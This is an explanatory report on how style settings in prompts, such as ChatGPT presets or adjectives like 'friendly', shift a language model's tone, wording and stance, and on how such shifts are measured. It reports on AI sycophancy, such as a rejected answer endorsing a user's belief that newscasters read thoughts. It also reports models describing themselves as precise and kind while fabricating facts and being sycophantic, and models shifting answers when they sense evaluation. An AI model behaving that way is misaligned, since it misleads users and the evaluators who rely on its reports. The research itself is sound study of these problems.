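# How Style Settings in a Prompt Change a Language Model's Tone, Wording and Attitude

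## What is a style parameter, and what counts as a shift in attitude?

A style parameter is a word, number or named preset in a prompt that specifies how a language model should sound. A company may write "be friendly" into the instructions for its customer-service bot, a researcher may ask for "formality 4 out of 5", and a ChatGPT user can pick "Candid" from a menu. Each such value is a setting, and the requested trait is the target style. People usually expect a setting to make an answer warmer or drier without changing its content. Testing whether the content stays the same requires care in deciding what counts as manner.

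OpenAI's help page *Customizing your ChatGPT personality* shows ChatGPT's answer under each preset to a user who asks whether they could teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket. The Default answer opens with "Technically… maybe" and describes something more "adorably chaotic" than Wimbledon. The Candid answer opens with "Short answer: not really—at least not in the way you're picturing."

The tone is playful in one answer and blunt in the other. The word choice also differs, with "challenges" in Default and "blockers" in Candid. The facts are nearly the same, since both answers include the claim that raccoons have clever paws, which a zoologist could check regardless of tone. But "maybe" has become "not really", which looks like a change of stance, the position a text takes on a question.

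The pair may not show a shift in attitude. A third answer on the same page, under Efficient, explains that a trained raccoon might hold a racket or tap a ball for food but could not play tennis in any meaningful sense. Both verdicts are consistent with that explanation, depending on what "use" means. So one reader could score the pair as a shift in stance and another as two phrasings of the same view, unless somebody first makes the question more specific, for example by asking whether a trained raccoon would ever hit a ball with the racket.

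Agreement with the user is a separate matter, and the raccoon question can't show it because the user offers no opinion. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, has a better example. A user writes that television newscasters can read the user's thoughts. In the answer OpenAI approves, the assistant acknowledges that the user has noticed what feels like a strong link, suggests coincidence, and asks about times when the link failed. In the answer OpenAI rejects, the assistant replies "That makes perfect sense". Both answers are gentle, and a judge scoring only warmth might rate them about equally, but only the rejected one endorses the belief. OpenAI's rule is to affirm the person's emotional experience without affirming an ungrounded belief, which assumes that a model can do one without the other.

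Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user when the evidence doesn't warrant it. Agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault, so a reader has to know what the evidence supports before calling a response sycophantic, whatever its tone.

An attitude shift is a change in stance, in agreement with the user, or in the treatment of people and evidence. Another user on OpenAI's help page says that somebody read their message an hour ago and asks whether they are overthinking it. Under Professional, ChatGPT answers that they probably are. Under Efficient, it tells the user that they are "assuming intent from silence" and cannot conclude anything without more data. The two answers differ in how much evidence they require for a verdict and in how they treat the worried user.

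### How a style word can reach the content

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary given all the text so far, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. The model learns to do this in pretraining, the long first phase of training, in which it predicts the next token across a huge collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. As it does so, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that a pretrained model already works as a rudimentary assistant when given a text laid out as a dialogue with a helpful assistant, because a helpful reply is then the likely continuation.

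Developers then train the model further, which changes its weights. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset, while reinforcement learning scores the model's own outputs and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. The model processes these instructions as more text that comes before the answer, without any change to its weights.

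A style setting in a system prompt therefore works by changing what the model conditions on. Without it, the model draws from P(answer | question), the probability of each possible answer given the question. With a setting s, it draws from P(answer | question, s). Written out token by token:

P(answer | question, s) = P(token 1 | question, s) × P(token 2 | question, s, token 1) × P(token 3 | question, s, tokens 1 and 2) × …

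A language model conditions on the style setting when it generates each token. The same process determines tone and substance, so "be candid" can affect whether the model writes "not" or "maybe" as well as whether it picks a blunt word or a soft one.

A setting can even influence the verdict indirectly, by acting only on an answer's opening words. Suppose, using invented numbers, that answers to the raccoon question open with either "Technically…" or "Short answer:", and that the verdict is favourable in 80% of answers with the first opening and 30% of those with the second, whatever the setting. If a neutral prompt produces "Technically…" in 70% of answers, then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 65% of all answers are favourable. If a candid setting cuts that opening to 10% of answers, the favourable share falls by 30 points, to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 35%.

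A style word can therefore affect content. How often and how strongly it does so depends on what the model learned. A well-trained model might give the same verdict under every setting. This would be independent control in the strict sense, meaning that P(stance | question, s) = P(stance | question) for every s.

*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) scores each answer for how strongly it shows a trait, then takes the expected score over all the answers the model might give to a question x under a requested persona c. An attitude shift is the difference between two such expected scores, one with the setting and one without. The raccoon pair alone does not prove a shift, because the model draws its words at random and Default could produce "not really" on the next try.

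### The forms a setting takes

The plainest form is an adjective. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, used about the smallest one possible. Their neutral system prompt tells the model that it is having a conversation about a given topic. Their styled prompt adds one sentence, "Please be friendly in your response", or the same with another adjective. (Both also carry a target word count, so that longer answers don't win comparisons by being longer.)

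To find out which adjectives people use, they screened 586 papers on chatbots and dialogue systems from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics, and extracted style words from the agent prompts in 125 of them. Sixteen words appeared in at least five papers. They dropped "concise", "detailed" and "short", which concern length, leaving thirteen: efficient, impartial, expert, helpful, outgoing, friendly, curious, polite, engaging, empathetic, professional, informative and caring.

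Some style parameters affect more than how the text sounds. "Impartial" sets a stance, and "expert" and "informative" call for a certain kind of content. A side effect is a measurable change in a trait the setting did not specify. If a model stops taking sides, that can be a side effect of "friendly", but it is the intended effect of "impartial". *From Instruction to Output*, a survey of prompting methods by Zaib and Alhazmi (2026), places requests for a formal or casual tone alongside prompts that assign a role, such as advising on a thesis "as a supervisor". A role specifies more than a tone, because supervisors have opinions about theses as well as a way of talking.

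A style parameter can be a number on a scale. If a developer puts "humor: 3" straight into the prompt, the model has to interpret the 3 from its training alone. *Navigating the Synchrony–Stability Frontier in Adaptive Chatbots* (Brandt, 2025) describes a system that keeps the numbers outside the prompt. It scores style on eight measures: informality, sentiment, sentence length, readability, the share of function words such as pronouns and articles, and the frequency of social, cognitive and emotional vocabulary. Each score is a distance from the chatbot's usual style, and a fixed rule turns any score that crosses a threshold into a plain-English instruction for the model. Two nearby scores on the same side of a threshold produce the same prompt, so the scale is coarser than it looks.

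A named preset bundles several requests under one label, as ChatGPT's menu does. A control token is a code that developers attach to training texts of a certain kind, so that the same code in a later prompt produces that kind of text. Activation steering adds a vector to the model's internal activations while it writes, as in the experiments of *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026). The vector's strength is a style parameter because it is a number that sets a style, but it acts outside the prompt and bypasses language, so results from it don't automatically carry over to a sentence in a system prompt.

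Zaib and Alhazmi compare prompting with alternatives such as fine-tuning. A prompt needs no training and a developer can change it in seconds, while fine-tuning gives more consistent results but needs more data and computing. Style prompts are so common largely because they take so little time and computing to set up.

### ChatGPT's controls in late 2026

ChatGPT offers ordinary users two of these forms. *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* (Komando, 2026), a consumer technology column, lists them as of October 2026. "Base style and tone" had seven presets: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Below it were four "characteristics" (warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji), each of which the user could set to More, Default or Less. OpenAI announced the characteristics on December 19, 2025, according to Engadget's *You can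 now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*.

A preset applies to every chat, including old ones, though OpenAI notes that saved memories and the user's own custom instructions can override or weaken it. It affects only how ChatGPT talks to the user, so if someone with Friendly selected asks for an email draft or code, the style of that text should follow the request instead.

OpenAI says a preset "only guides how ChatGPT communicates" and doesn't change its capabilities or safety rules. Komando also tells readers that the dials change tone, not accuracy. That is a sensible warning against trusting an answer more because it is blunt, but Komando offers no test to support it. OpenAI's descriptions of the presets cover more than tone. They say that Candid gives "clear callouts of risks, gaps, and trade-offs", Friendly brings out likely outcomes and occasionally asks a clarifying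 question, and Efficient may include citations. An answer that names three risks contains claims that an answer without them doesn't, and a user deciding whether to sign a lease needs those claims as the substance of the answer.

The warmth control comes closer to a pure style setting. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* says that less warmth should keep "the same response length and completeness" and only make the tone more neutral. Yet the advice also differs between its two sample answers to a request for job-interview tips, which are meant to isolate warmth. The warmer answer begins "You've got this" and recommends a few strong stories, practicing out loud and being curious about the team. The cooler answer also recommends examples and practice, but adds researching the company and confirming logistics. Read literally, "You've got this" is also a prediction about a stranger's interview.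 These are short samples on a help page, so they are weak evidence of how the setting behaves in general.

Outsiders can't easily check what instructions a preset contains. A January 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, titled "5.2 Personality System Prompt Update", announces a more conversational default personality for GPT-5.2 Instant, so at least the default style depends on a system prompt. Under the *Model Spec*, models should keep the wording of such prompts private by default. If a researcher finds that the Candid preset produces more criticism, the criticism may therefore be a side effect or the result of an instruction to criticise more.

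### What "persona-like" claims

A shift is "persona-like" when several traits change together as they would in one kind of human speaker. An example would be a model that, when told to be sarcastic, also becomes more sceptical and less deferential, since those traits tend to go together in some people. The term describes the model's outputs and does not imply that the model has an inner character or that anyone has explained why the traits changed.

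*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes "persona" as a slippery term and defines it as the set of traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's texts. Under this definition, a person who writes formally at work and casually to friends is still one persona, provided their values stay the same. Similarly, a model that turns casual on request resembles one speaker in a different situation if it keeps its positions, but seems more like a different speaker if its positions change too.

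Marks, Lindsey and Olah make the much stronger claim that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, "the Assistant", whose traits then largely determine how the product behaves. They distinguish this character from the model that simulates it, and say they are unsure how complete their account is. One can observe persona-like changes without accepting any of this account.

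### The user's own tone

The style someone requests from the model is different from the style the user writes in. Both can change an answer, and studies of "tone" often mix them. An experimenter can test a style setting by varying the instruction while keeping the user's message identical, or test user tone by rewriting the message to be curt, polite or anxious while keeping the instruction the same.

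Whether a prompt displays a style or requests one affects how to interpret a change in the model's answer. An anxious message gives information about the person who wrote it, so a good adviser might reasonably answer it differently, but an instruction to sound warm gives no information about the topic. If the model's verdict changes when only the instruction has changed, nothing about the case justifies the change. Some prompts do both, such as "pls explain this in a chill way lol", which requests a casual style and is written in one.

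Adaptive chatbots are designed to set their style according to the user's tone. Brandt's system scores the style of each incoming message, computes a target style for the reply, and rewrites its own style instructions to match. Brandt simulated this on 162 logged conversations between people and a companion chatbot. When the target followed every shift in the user's style, the chatbot's consistency from one turn to the next was 0.542, on a scale where 1 means identical style. Smoothing and capping the adjustments raised consistency to 0.878 but made the match with the user's style 17% looser. If a cheerful user gets a more agreeable answer from a system like this, the cause could be the cheerful message or the instruction it triggered. Separating the two requires an experiment that holds one of them fixed.

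## How is a change in tone, wording or attitude measured?

To measure the effect of a style setting, researchers compare a model's answers with and without it. They use five kinds of method: counts and formulas, probability scores, comparisons by another language model, human ratings, and personality questionnaires. Most of these work reasonably well for tone or wording. Attitude is harder to measure, and questionnaires, though they seem suited to it, predict a model's behavior poorly.

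### Counts and formulas

The simplest measure is a word count. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) compares warmer and colder prompts by the log-odds of their words. For each word, the method divides the odds of finding it in the warm set by the odds of finding it in the cold set, then takes the logarithm. It also adds background counts from the whole collection, so that a word that appears twice in one set and never in the other doesn't get an enormous score.

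In the comparison for Llama-3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, "hi", "help", "could" and "wondering" marked the warm prompts, while "just", "answer", "tell" and "give" marked the cold ones. This result concerns the user's tone, but the same method works on a model's answers. A count finds the words that differ but doesn't explain why they differ. For example, the cold list also includes "the", which isn't a cold word.

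Formulas combine several counts into one score. The Flesch-Kincaid grade estimates the US school year a reader needs to have reached to follow a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The Heylighen-Dewaele score estimates formality from the parts of speech, each as a percentage of all words:

formality = (nouns + adjectives + prepositions + articles − pronouns − verbs − adverbs − interjections + 100) ÷ 2

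The idea is that formal text names things, while informal text relies on a shared context and uses more words like "I" and "here".

The size of a change in grade or formality score doesn't show whether the stance changed. Suppose a user asks whether to sign a lease. The answer "Don't sign the lease yet" has a grade of −1.8, and "Signing the lease at present would be inadvisable" has a grade of 8.2. The grade correctly reflects a large change in wording, but the advice is the same. If the last word becomes "advisable", the advice reverses, but the grade only falls to 6.7. The formality score doesn't change, because both words are adjectives.

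Their advantage is that they are deterministic. The same text always gets the same score, and anyone can check the calculation.

### Side effects as distances

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured how well models follow requests to rewrite a text. They scored the rewrites with formulas because, if a model had done the scoring, an apparent failure could have been the scorer's mistake.

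Their framework treats each text as a point in a space. The axes are measurable attributes, scaled to run from 0 to 1. They used four: reading difficulty (the Flesch-Kincaid grade), formality (the Heylighen-Dewaele score), diversity of vocabulary, and length. A rewriting request then involves three points. The original text is at z₀, the user wants it at z*, and the model's rewrite lands at ẑ. Steering error is the distance by which the rewrite misses the target:

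steering error = ‖z* − ẑ‖

The double bars mean ordinary straight-line length. Chang and colleagues score a model by its typical steering error over many texts and goals.

They also split the miss into two components. One lies along the line from z₀ to z*, and it is large when the model does too much or too little of what the user asked. The other lies at right angles to that line, and it is large when the model moves the text in some other direction. Writing u for the direction of the request, which is (z* − z₀) divided by its own length, the two measures are:

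miscalibration = |(z* − ẑ) · u| ÷ ‖z* − z₀‖

orthogonality = ‖(z* − ẑ) − ((z* − ẑ) · u) u‖ ÷ ‖ẑ − z₀‖

Miscalibration is measured relative to the size of the change the user requested, and orthogonality is measured relative to the size of the change the model made.

For example, take a text with difficulty 0.4 and formality 0.5. The user asks for a harder version at (0.7, 0.5), and the model produces one at (0.6, 0.7). It misses by 0.1 in difficulty and 0.2 in formality:

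steering error = √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22

miscalibration = 0.1 ÷ 0.3 = 0.33

orthogonality = 0.2 ÷ √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.71

The rewrite's difficulty rose by two-thirds of the requested amount, and its formality rose just as much. Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested and actual directions of change, which is 45 degrees here. It is 0 when the text moves along the requested line and 1 when it moves at right angles to that line.

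Neither ratio is enough alone. A model that returns the text unchanged makes no sideways movement, so it looks perfect on orthogonality even though its miscalibration is 1. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B copied the source text in 135 of 1,024 cases.

Orthogonality can also be high when the model changes only requested attributes, but in the wrong proportions. If a user asks for 0.3 more difficulty and 0.3 more formality and gets only the difficulty, orthogonality is again 0.71, even though no other attribute changed. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the model changed something the user hadn't mentioned. This matters for the main results because most of the attributes were part of each request.

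For the main test, Chang and colleagues took 64 texts from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and plot synopses, and gave each one 32 goals. Each goal was to change three of the four attributes, using prompts like "make this slightly more formal". They spread the goals evenly over the range of possible goals, so a rare request such as "more formal but shorter" counted as much as a common one.

Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger Meta model, had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing levels at random. Its median orthogonality was 0.718, the best of any model tested. That is almost the same as in the two-attribute example above, but it is a better result in four dimensions, where a step in a random direction would typically score about 0.9. The rewrites moved towards the target, but at an angle of roughly 46 degrees from the direct path. Larger models came closer to the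 requested amount of change (median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.455 between the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1), but the direction of the change was hardly more accurate.

The cleaner evidence for side effects comes from difficulty and formality alone. When the prompt asked Llama-3.3-70B for harder text and gave no direction on formality, formality tended to rise too. The model's median steering error was also higher when the user wanted the two attributes to move in opposite directions (0.535) than when the user wanted them to move the same way, such as harder and more formal (0.404).

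The formulas don't make this result inevitable. A text with long sentences, long words and many pronouns would score as hard to read but not formal. Such texts may be rare in training data, but Chang and colleagues got closer to the targets by sampling many rewrites and keeping the best.

The models in this study are now old, and the newest were released in spring 2025. They range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, along with versions of Llama 3, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. The closest later evidence comes from Cho and colleagues, who found unrequested style changes in models including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Their results suggest that side effects have persisted, but they tested one-word style instructions and used a model as the judge, so their results can't be used to update the 0.452 figure.

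### Warmth as a ratio of probabilities

In *HumT DumT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) measure warmth with a family of scores called SocioT. They use GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to compute the probability of a text with "The friend said" in front of it, and again with "The stranger said". The text counts as warm if it is more probable coming from a friend.

The full score uses four warm speakers (friend, lover, mentor and idol) and four cold ones (stranger, enemy, examiner and dictator):

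warmth(s) = log [P₊(s) ÷ P₋(s)]

Here P₊(s) is the sum of the probabilities of text s with each warm phrase in front of it, and P₋(s) is the same sum for the cold phrases. Cheng and colleagues average each probability over 100 runs and use only the first 300 characters of the text. A score of 0 means the text is equally likely from a warm or a cold speaker, and 0.7 means it is about twice as likely from a warm one.

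Real differences tend to be much smaller than that. A sister score, HumT, measures human-like tone by comparing "he said" and "she said" with "it said". In one collection of rated conversations, the answers users preferred and the ones they rejected differed by 0.04 on average, or about 4% in likelihood. (Users preferred the less human-like answers.)

To validate the scores, four students labelled texts as warm or cold, human-like or not, and so on. Their agreement on warmth was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa above 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Texts they labelled warm got higher warmth scores on average. This is reasonable support for the scores, but the students were familiar with the project and the supporting data are all in English.

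Warm texts contained more "you", more personal pronouns and more positive words. Cold texts had longer words and sentences, and more vocabulary about politics and power. So a kind explanation of election law might score as cold because of its topic. Cheng and colleagues tried to limit this problem by pairing speakers from similar contexts, such as "idol" and "dictator".

The scores also overlap. In model outputs, human-like tone correlated at 0.87 with social closeness and at 0.45 with warmth. The texts may combine these qualities, or "my friend said" and "she said" may pick up the same words. If a "warm" setting raises all three scores, a researcher can't treat the increases as three separate findings.

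SocioT covers only about the first fifty words of an answer, so it would miss a harsh verdict that follows a kind opening. It also can't check whether an answer agrees with something false. In OpenAI's example of a user who thinks newscasters can read their thoughts, a friend might say either the approved answer or the sycophantic one.

The score works best as a check on the target style. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used it to confirm that fine-tuning had made models warmer on prompts held back from training. It needed a separate test to check whether the answers were still correct.

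### Comparison by a model judge

A language model can also do the scoring directly. In Cho and colleagues' procedure, a judge model receives two answers to the same message, one written with a style setting and one without. The judge must choose which answer shows more of a trait, such as professionalism, by replying "A" or "B", with no ties allowed. The answers appear in random order because judges can favour whichever comes first. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the styled answer. A win rate of 50% means the setting made no detectable difference to that trait.

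For instance, when Llama-3.1-8B was told to be friendly, its answers won 188 of 500 comparisons on professionalism, or 37.6%. If the setting had no effect, a gap this large would occur by chance about three times in 100 million.

That calculation treats the 500 comparisons as independent, but they aren't, because they come from only 100 messages. Each message has five styled answers, which are all compared with the same neutral answer. Cho and colleagues therefore also averaged the results within each message and repeated the test. Of the 16 side effects they had picked out for closer study, 15 remained statistically significant. The exception was GPT-5-mini's apparent increase in empathy when told to be professional (p = 0.059).

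Measurements of style need to control for answer length. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had people and model judges rate how verbose various models were, meaning how much they added unwanted disclaimers, preambles and offers. The model judges' ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, and the human ratings at only 0.44. A judge whose ratings track length this closely could report a change in style when the answers had only become longer.

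Cho and colleagues guard against this by including a target word count in their prompts. For each message and model, they set the target at the average length of five neutral answers written with no limit. The styled and neutral answers came out at similar lengths, which makes the comparison fairer but removes part of the effect if friendly answers are naturally longer. Someone using a friendly chatbot with no word limit would also get the extra sentences and any claims in them.

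A win rate measures how often the judge notices a difference, not how large it is. Adding "Happy to help!" to every answer and rewriting every sentence in a friendlier tone might both win 95% of comparisons on friendliness.

To check the judge's reliability, Cho and colleagues had a second model, GPT-5.5, repeat more than 840,000 of the judgments that GPT-OSS-120B had made. The two models agreed 76% of the time (a kappa of 0.52), which is only about halfway between the 50% or so expected by chance and perfect agreement. But when the judgments were averaged into win rates, the correlation between the two models was 0.98.

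These figures are compatible because random disagreements cancel out over hundreds of comparisons. Errors that both judges share remain, so if every model judge scores exclamation marks as empathy, adding a second judge won't reveal the error. Cho and colleagues therefore say their check is "not human construct validation".

### Human ratings

In Contreras's study, both people and model judges rated language models' answers on five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The study covered 25 models, each of which answered 20 everyday prompts five times. Three model judges rated all 2,500 answers, and 151 paid raters gave 906 ratings to a sample of 300 of them.

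People often disagreed about a single answer. Averaging dozens of ratings per model gave steadier scores, which correlated with the judges' scores at 0.51 on average. The correlation was highest, at 0.63, for guardedness, meaning caution and a tendency to refuse ambiguous requests. It was lowest, at 0.25 with a margin of error that includes zero, for deference, meaning staying within the request and withholding judgment.

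Deference is arguably the closest of the five to an attitude, so this is some reason, though not a strong one, to trust model judges less on attitude than on tone. There were only 25 models, and the human ratings of deference were themselves among the least reliable. Contreras also compared different models, and judges might do better or worse at comparing one model with and without a style setting.

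Human raters are the natural judges of whether a text sounds warm, because warmth depends on how people hear it, but they are not necessarily able to judge whether the text is right. A rater who knows nothing about tenancy law can find advice about a lease friendly and professional without noticing that it is bad.

The question raters are asked also matters. Cheng and colleagues asked people to choose between ordinary Llama 3 answers and answers from a version the researchers had trained to sound less human. Some people chose the ordinary answers for being "personable", while others rejected them as "too friendly", so both groups had noticed the same tone. Overall, 36% preferred the ordinary answers and 40% the less human-sounding ones. A reader who saw only these totals could conclude that the difference in tone hardly mattered.

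### Do questionnaires measure attitude?

In a personality questionnaire, the model rates statements about itself, such as "I am the life of the party", usually from 1 to 5. The most common questionnaires measure the Big Five traits from psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They are easy to run and appear to measure attitude directly.

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) make the best case for questionnaires in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They gave 18 models, including GPT-4o, one questionnaire with 300 items and another with 44. They put each item in a separate prompt so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones, and repeated both questionnaires with 1,250 combinations of short biographies and instructions. GPT-4o's scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.90,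 but the correlation was close to zero in models not trained to follow instructions.

They then used prompts to request nine levels of each trait, combining 104 adjectives, such as "talkative" and "silent", with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely". In 11 of the 12 models they tested, the requested level and the questionnaire score had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. In the model they use as an illustration, the traits they hadn't asked it to change stayed fairly stable. By this measure, a style setting seems to control a trait precisely.

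Measuring a style setting with a questionnaire may be circular. If the prompt tells a model to be extremely talkative, a high score on a question about being the life of the party may only show that the model can recognise related descriptions. Serapio-García and colleagues partly addressed this by having the models write social media posts, and the requested traits showed up in the text. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, cites their work as evidence that self-reports can predict performance on later tasks. But a cheerful post only shows how a model expresses itself, not whether a model with an "agreeable" setting will give in to a user who is wrong.

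Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested that kind of prediction in *The Personality Illusion* by giving 12 models questionnaires and then tasks from psychology. In the sycophancy task, the model answers a moral dilemma on its own, then answers it again when it is preceded by a user's opposing opinion. The score depends on whether the model changes its answer. The dilemmas have no correct answer, so the task measures conformity rather than error. Other tasks covered risk-taking, social bias and honesty about confidence.

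Only about 24% of the links between a questionnaire trait and a task result were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model did better, with 82% of its links in the expected direction.

Han and colleagues' test of an "agreeable" persona in the prompt bears most directly on style settings. They checked whether a model's scores could be used to tell that it had been given this persona. Self-reported agreeableness strongly predicted the persona (regression coefficient 3.95, p < 0.001), but sycophancy did not (0.03, p = 0.67). With one of the three persona wordings they tried, sycophancy was significantly linked to the persona, but far more weakly than self-reported agreeableness was.

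The questionnaire showed a large shift in attitude, but the conformity task mostly showed none. The task is the better guide because the concern about an agreeable setting is what the model will agree to.

Models' self-reports matched human ratings poorly even when the questionnaire was written for language models. The Big Five were designed for humans and may be the wrong traits to ask a model about, so Contreras wrote 300 new items about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. The models answered consistently, but their self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40.

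*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also found that self-reports predicted behaviour poorly across 25 models, even after it turned questionnaire statements into concrete scenarios so that the question and the behaviour matched closely.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, and their results help to explain the failures. They asked 11 models what they intended to do in a specific task, then ran the task in the same conversation. The answers on risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty correlated with behaviour at about 0.40, which is comparable to humans. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing under the same conditions. But when the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy collapsed.

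A likely reason is that in a shared conversation, the model conditions on its own earlier answers. After writing that it intends to stand by its judgment, it is more likely to continue in the same way. The questionnaire then acts as a prompt, which makes it a poor way to measure a deployed chatbot, because a deployed chatbot doesn't answer a questionnaire before each conversation.

A model's test answers can also be unreliable. *ActTraitBench* (2026) cites earlier findings that models often agree with contradictory statements, and that even leading models can give different answers when they repeat a test. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites evidence that models shift towards socially desirable answers once they can infer that someone is evaluating them. Contreras suggests that training may teach a model to describe itself as a good assistant without making it behave like one.

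Something like this may explain the results of Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*. They had 22 models rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposite traits and compared the profiles with known failures. Models described themselves as precise but made up facts, and described themselves as kind but were sycophantic. The mismatch is clearer for precision, because a model can be kind in tone and also agree too readily. A high score for kindness therefore isn't necessarily false, but it doesn't show whether the model is sycophantic.

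Checking a questionnaire against a model judge doesn't solve the problem either. For responsiveness, which covers being engaged and adapting to the user, Contreras found that self-reports correlated with the model judges' ratings at 0.53 but with human ratings of the same models at only 0.18. The correlation with the judges' ratings remained after controlling for length and formatting. With 25 models and a p-value of 0.04, the result could be due to chance. If it holds up, a model's self-reports can agree with a judge's ratings even when neither reflects how people see the model.

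A questionnaire can show that a setting has changed how a model describes itself, but to find an attitude shift, an experimenter needs to observe the model taking a position. For example, the experimenter can score its stance on the same policy question under each setting, or repeat a question with a user's opinion attached. Kocielnik and colleagues found that persona prompts made self-reports more consistent across conversations but didn't make behaviour match them.

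## Which traits change that the prompt did not ask for?

Asking for a friendly answer usually makes the answer friendlier, but often less professional too. The most detailed evidence comes from Cho and colleagues, who tested how each of thirteen adjectives affected the other twelve traits. Their one-word prompts resemble what developers write. Of the 340 chatbot agents in the papers Cho's team surveyed, 52% had a single style word in the prompt, and the most common words were "helpful" and "empathetic".

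They tested eight models, from small open ones such as Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Half of the 200 opening messages came from logs of people using chatbots, and include requests such as "how do I get rid of mosquitos?" The other half came from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday English conversations, and include "It's all over. I'm bankrupt." Each half covers ten topics, with ten messages on each.

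For all thirteen traits, a single judge, GPT-OSS-120B, compared each model's length-matched styled answers with that model's neutral answer to the same message, making about 1.35 million comparisons.

### How to read the matrix

The results for each model and kind of conversation form a 13 × 13 grid, with a row for each adjective used in the prompt and a column for each trait the judge compared. The win rate in each cell is above 50% if the trait became stronger and below 50% if it became weaker. In the "friendly" row, the cell under "friendly" shows whether the setting worked, and the other twelve show its side effects. Eight models and two kinds of conversation make 16 grids, each with 13 × 12 = 156 cells for traits the prompt did not ask for.

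On average, those cells were 16.6 points away from 50%, in either direction. If the settings had no effect, chance alone would produce an average distance of only 2 to 4 points, depending on how similar the five answers to each message are. The distance was at least 10 points in 59.1% of the cells. Nearly all of these (55.8% of the cells) also passed a significance test that corrects for testing 156 cells at once.

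The results varied widely between models and kinds of conversation. Across the grids, the average distance ranged from 7.8 to 22.3 points, and the share of cells that moved by at least 10 points ranged from 28.2% to 78.2%.

Many of these shifts are unsurprising. An answer that becomes more caring will probably seem more empathetic too, because the words mean almost the same thing. Cho and colleagues estimated how much such overlap matters by measuring the similarity of the adjectives with embeddings, lists of numbers that place words close together if people use them in similar ways. In a linear regression, similarity explained an average of 12.9% of the variance in win rates.

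The remaining 87.1% also includes noise and any relationship that isn't a straight line, so it doesn't measure how entangled the traits are. Embeddings are also an imperfect measure of meaning. They often place opposites such as "hot" and "cold" close together because both words appear in the same kinds of sentence.

### The Side Effect Score

Cho and colleagues also wanted to find the cells that contradict what the similarity of the words would suggest. They first put the two quantities on a common scale:

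N = (W − 0.5) ÷ (1.4826 × MAD of the win rates)

Z = (C − average C) ÷ (1.4826 × MAD of the similarities)

W is the win rate and C is the similarity of the two adjectives. MAD is the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme cells can't distort much, and the factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. The Side Effect Score (SES) is:

SES = |N − Z| × min(|N|, |Z|)

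This applies only if N and Z have opposite signs and the win rate differs significantly from 50%. Otherwise the score is 0.

For example, Llama-3.1-8B's friendly answers had a 37.6% win rate on professionalism. This is below 50%, so N is negative. "Friendly" and "professional" are more similar than the average pair of adjectives, so Z is positive. The score is about 1.78.

When N and Z have opposite signs, |N − Z| equals |N| + |Z|. If they were equally far from zero, each would be about 0.94 away, since (0.94 + 0.94) × 0.94 ≈ 1.77. If they weren't, the smaller distance would be less than 0.94. This isn't an extreme case, because at least one of the two measures, the drop in professionalism or the similarity of the words, was less than one standard deviation from its baseline.

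A change with a high score may not surprise a user. Most people would probably expect a friendly answer to be a bit less formal, even though the embedding places the two words close together. A very large effect can also have a low score. With N = −3 and Z = 0.1, for example, the score is only 3.1 × 0.1 = 0.31. The score also doesn't measure harm. Losing some professionalism matters little in a chat about opera, but it might matter more in a letter about a debt.

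Across all 16 grids, 1,400 of the 2,496 cells passed the corrected significance test, and 445 of those had a score above zero. The other 955 moved in the direction that word similarity predicts. Similarity therefore predicts the direction of a side effect better than its size.

### Which side effects appear on new messages?

For each model, Cho and colleagues picked the highest-scoring side effect in each kind of conversation. They considered only social adjectives, such as "friendly", for casual conversation and only practical ones, such as "expert", for task requests. Before trying to repair these effects, they measured them again on 160 new messages of each kind. The table shows the win rate on the unrequested trait.

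| Model | Casual conversation | Task requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | friendly → professional: 36% | impartial → professional: 55% |
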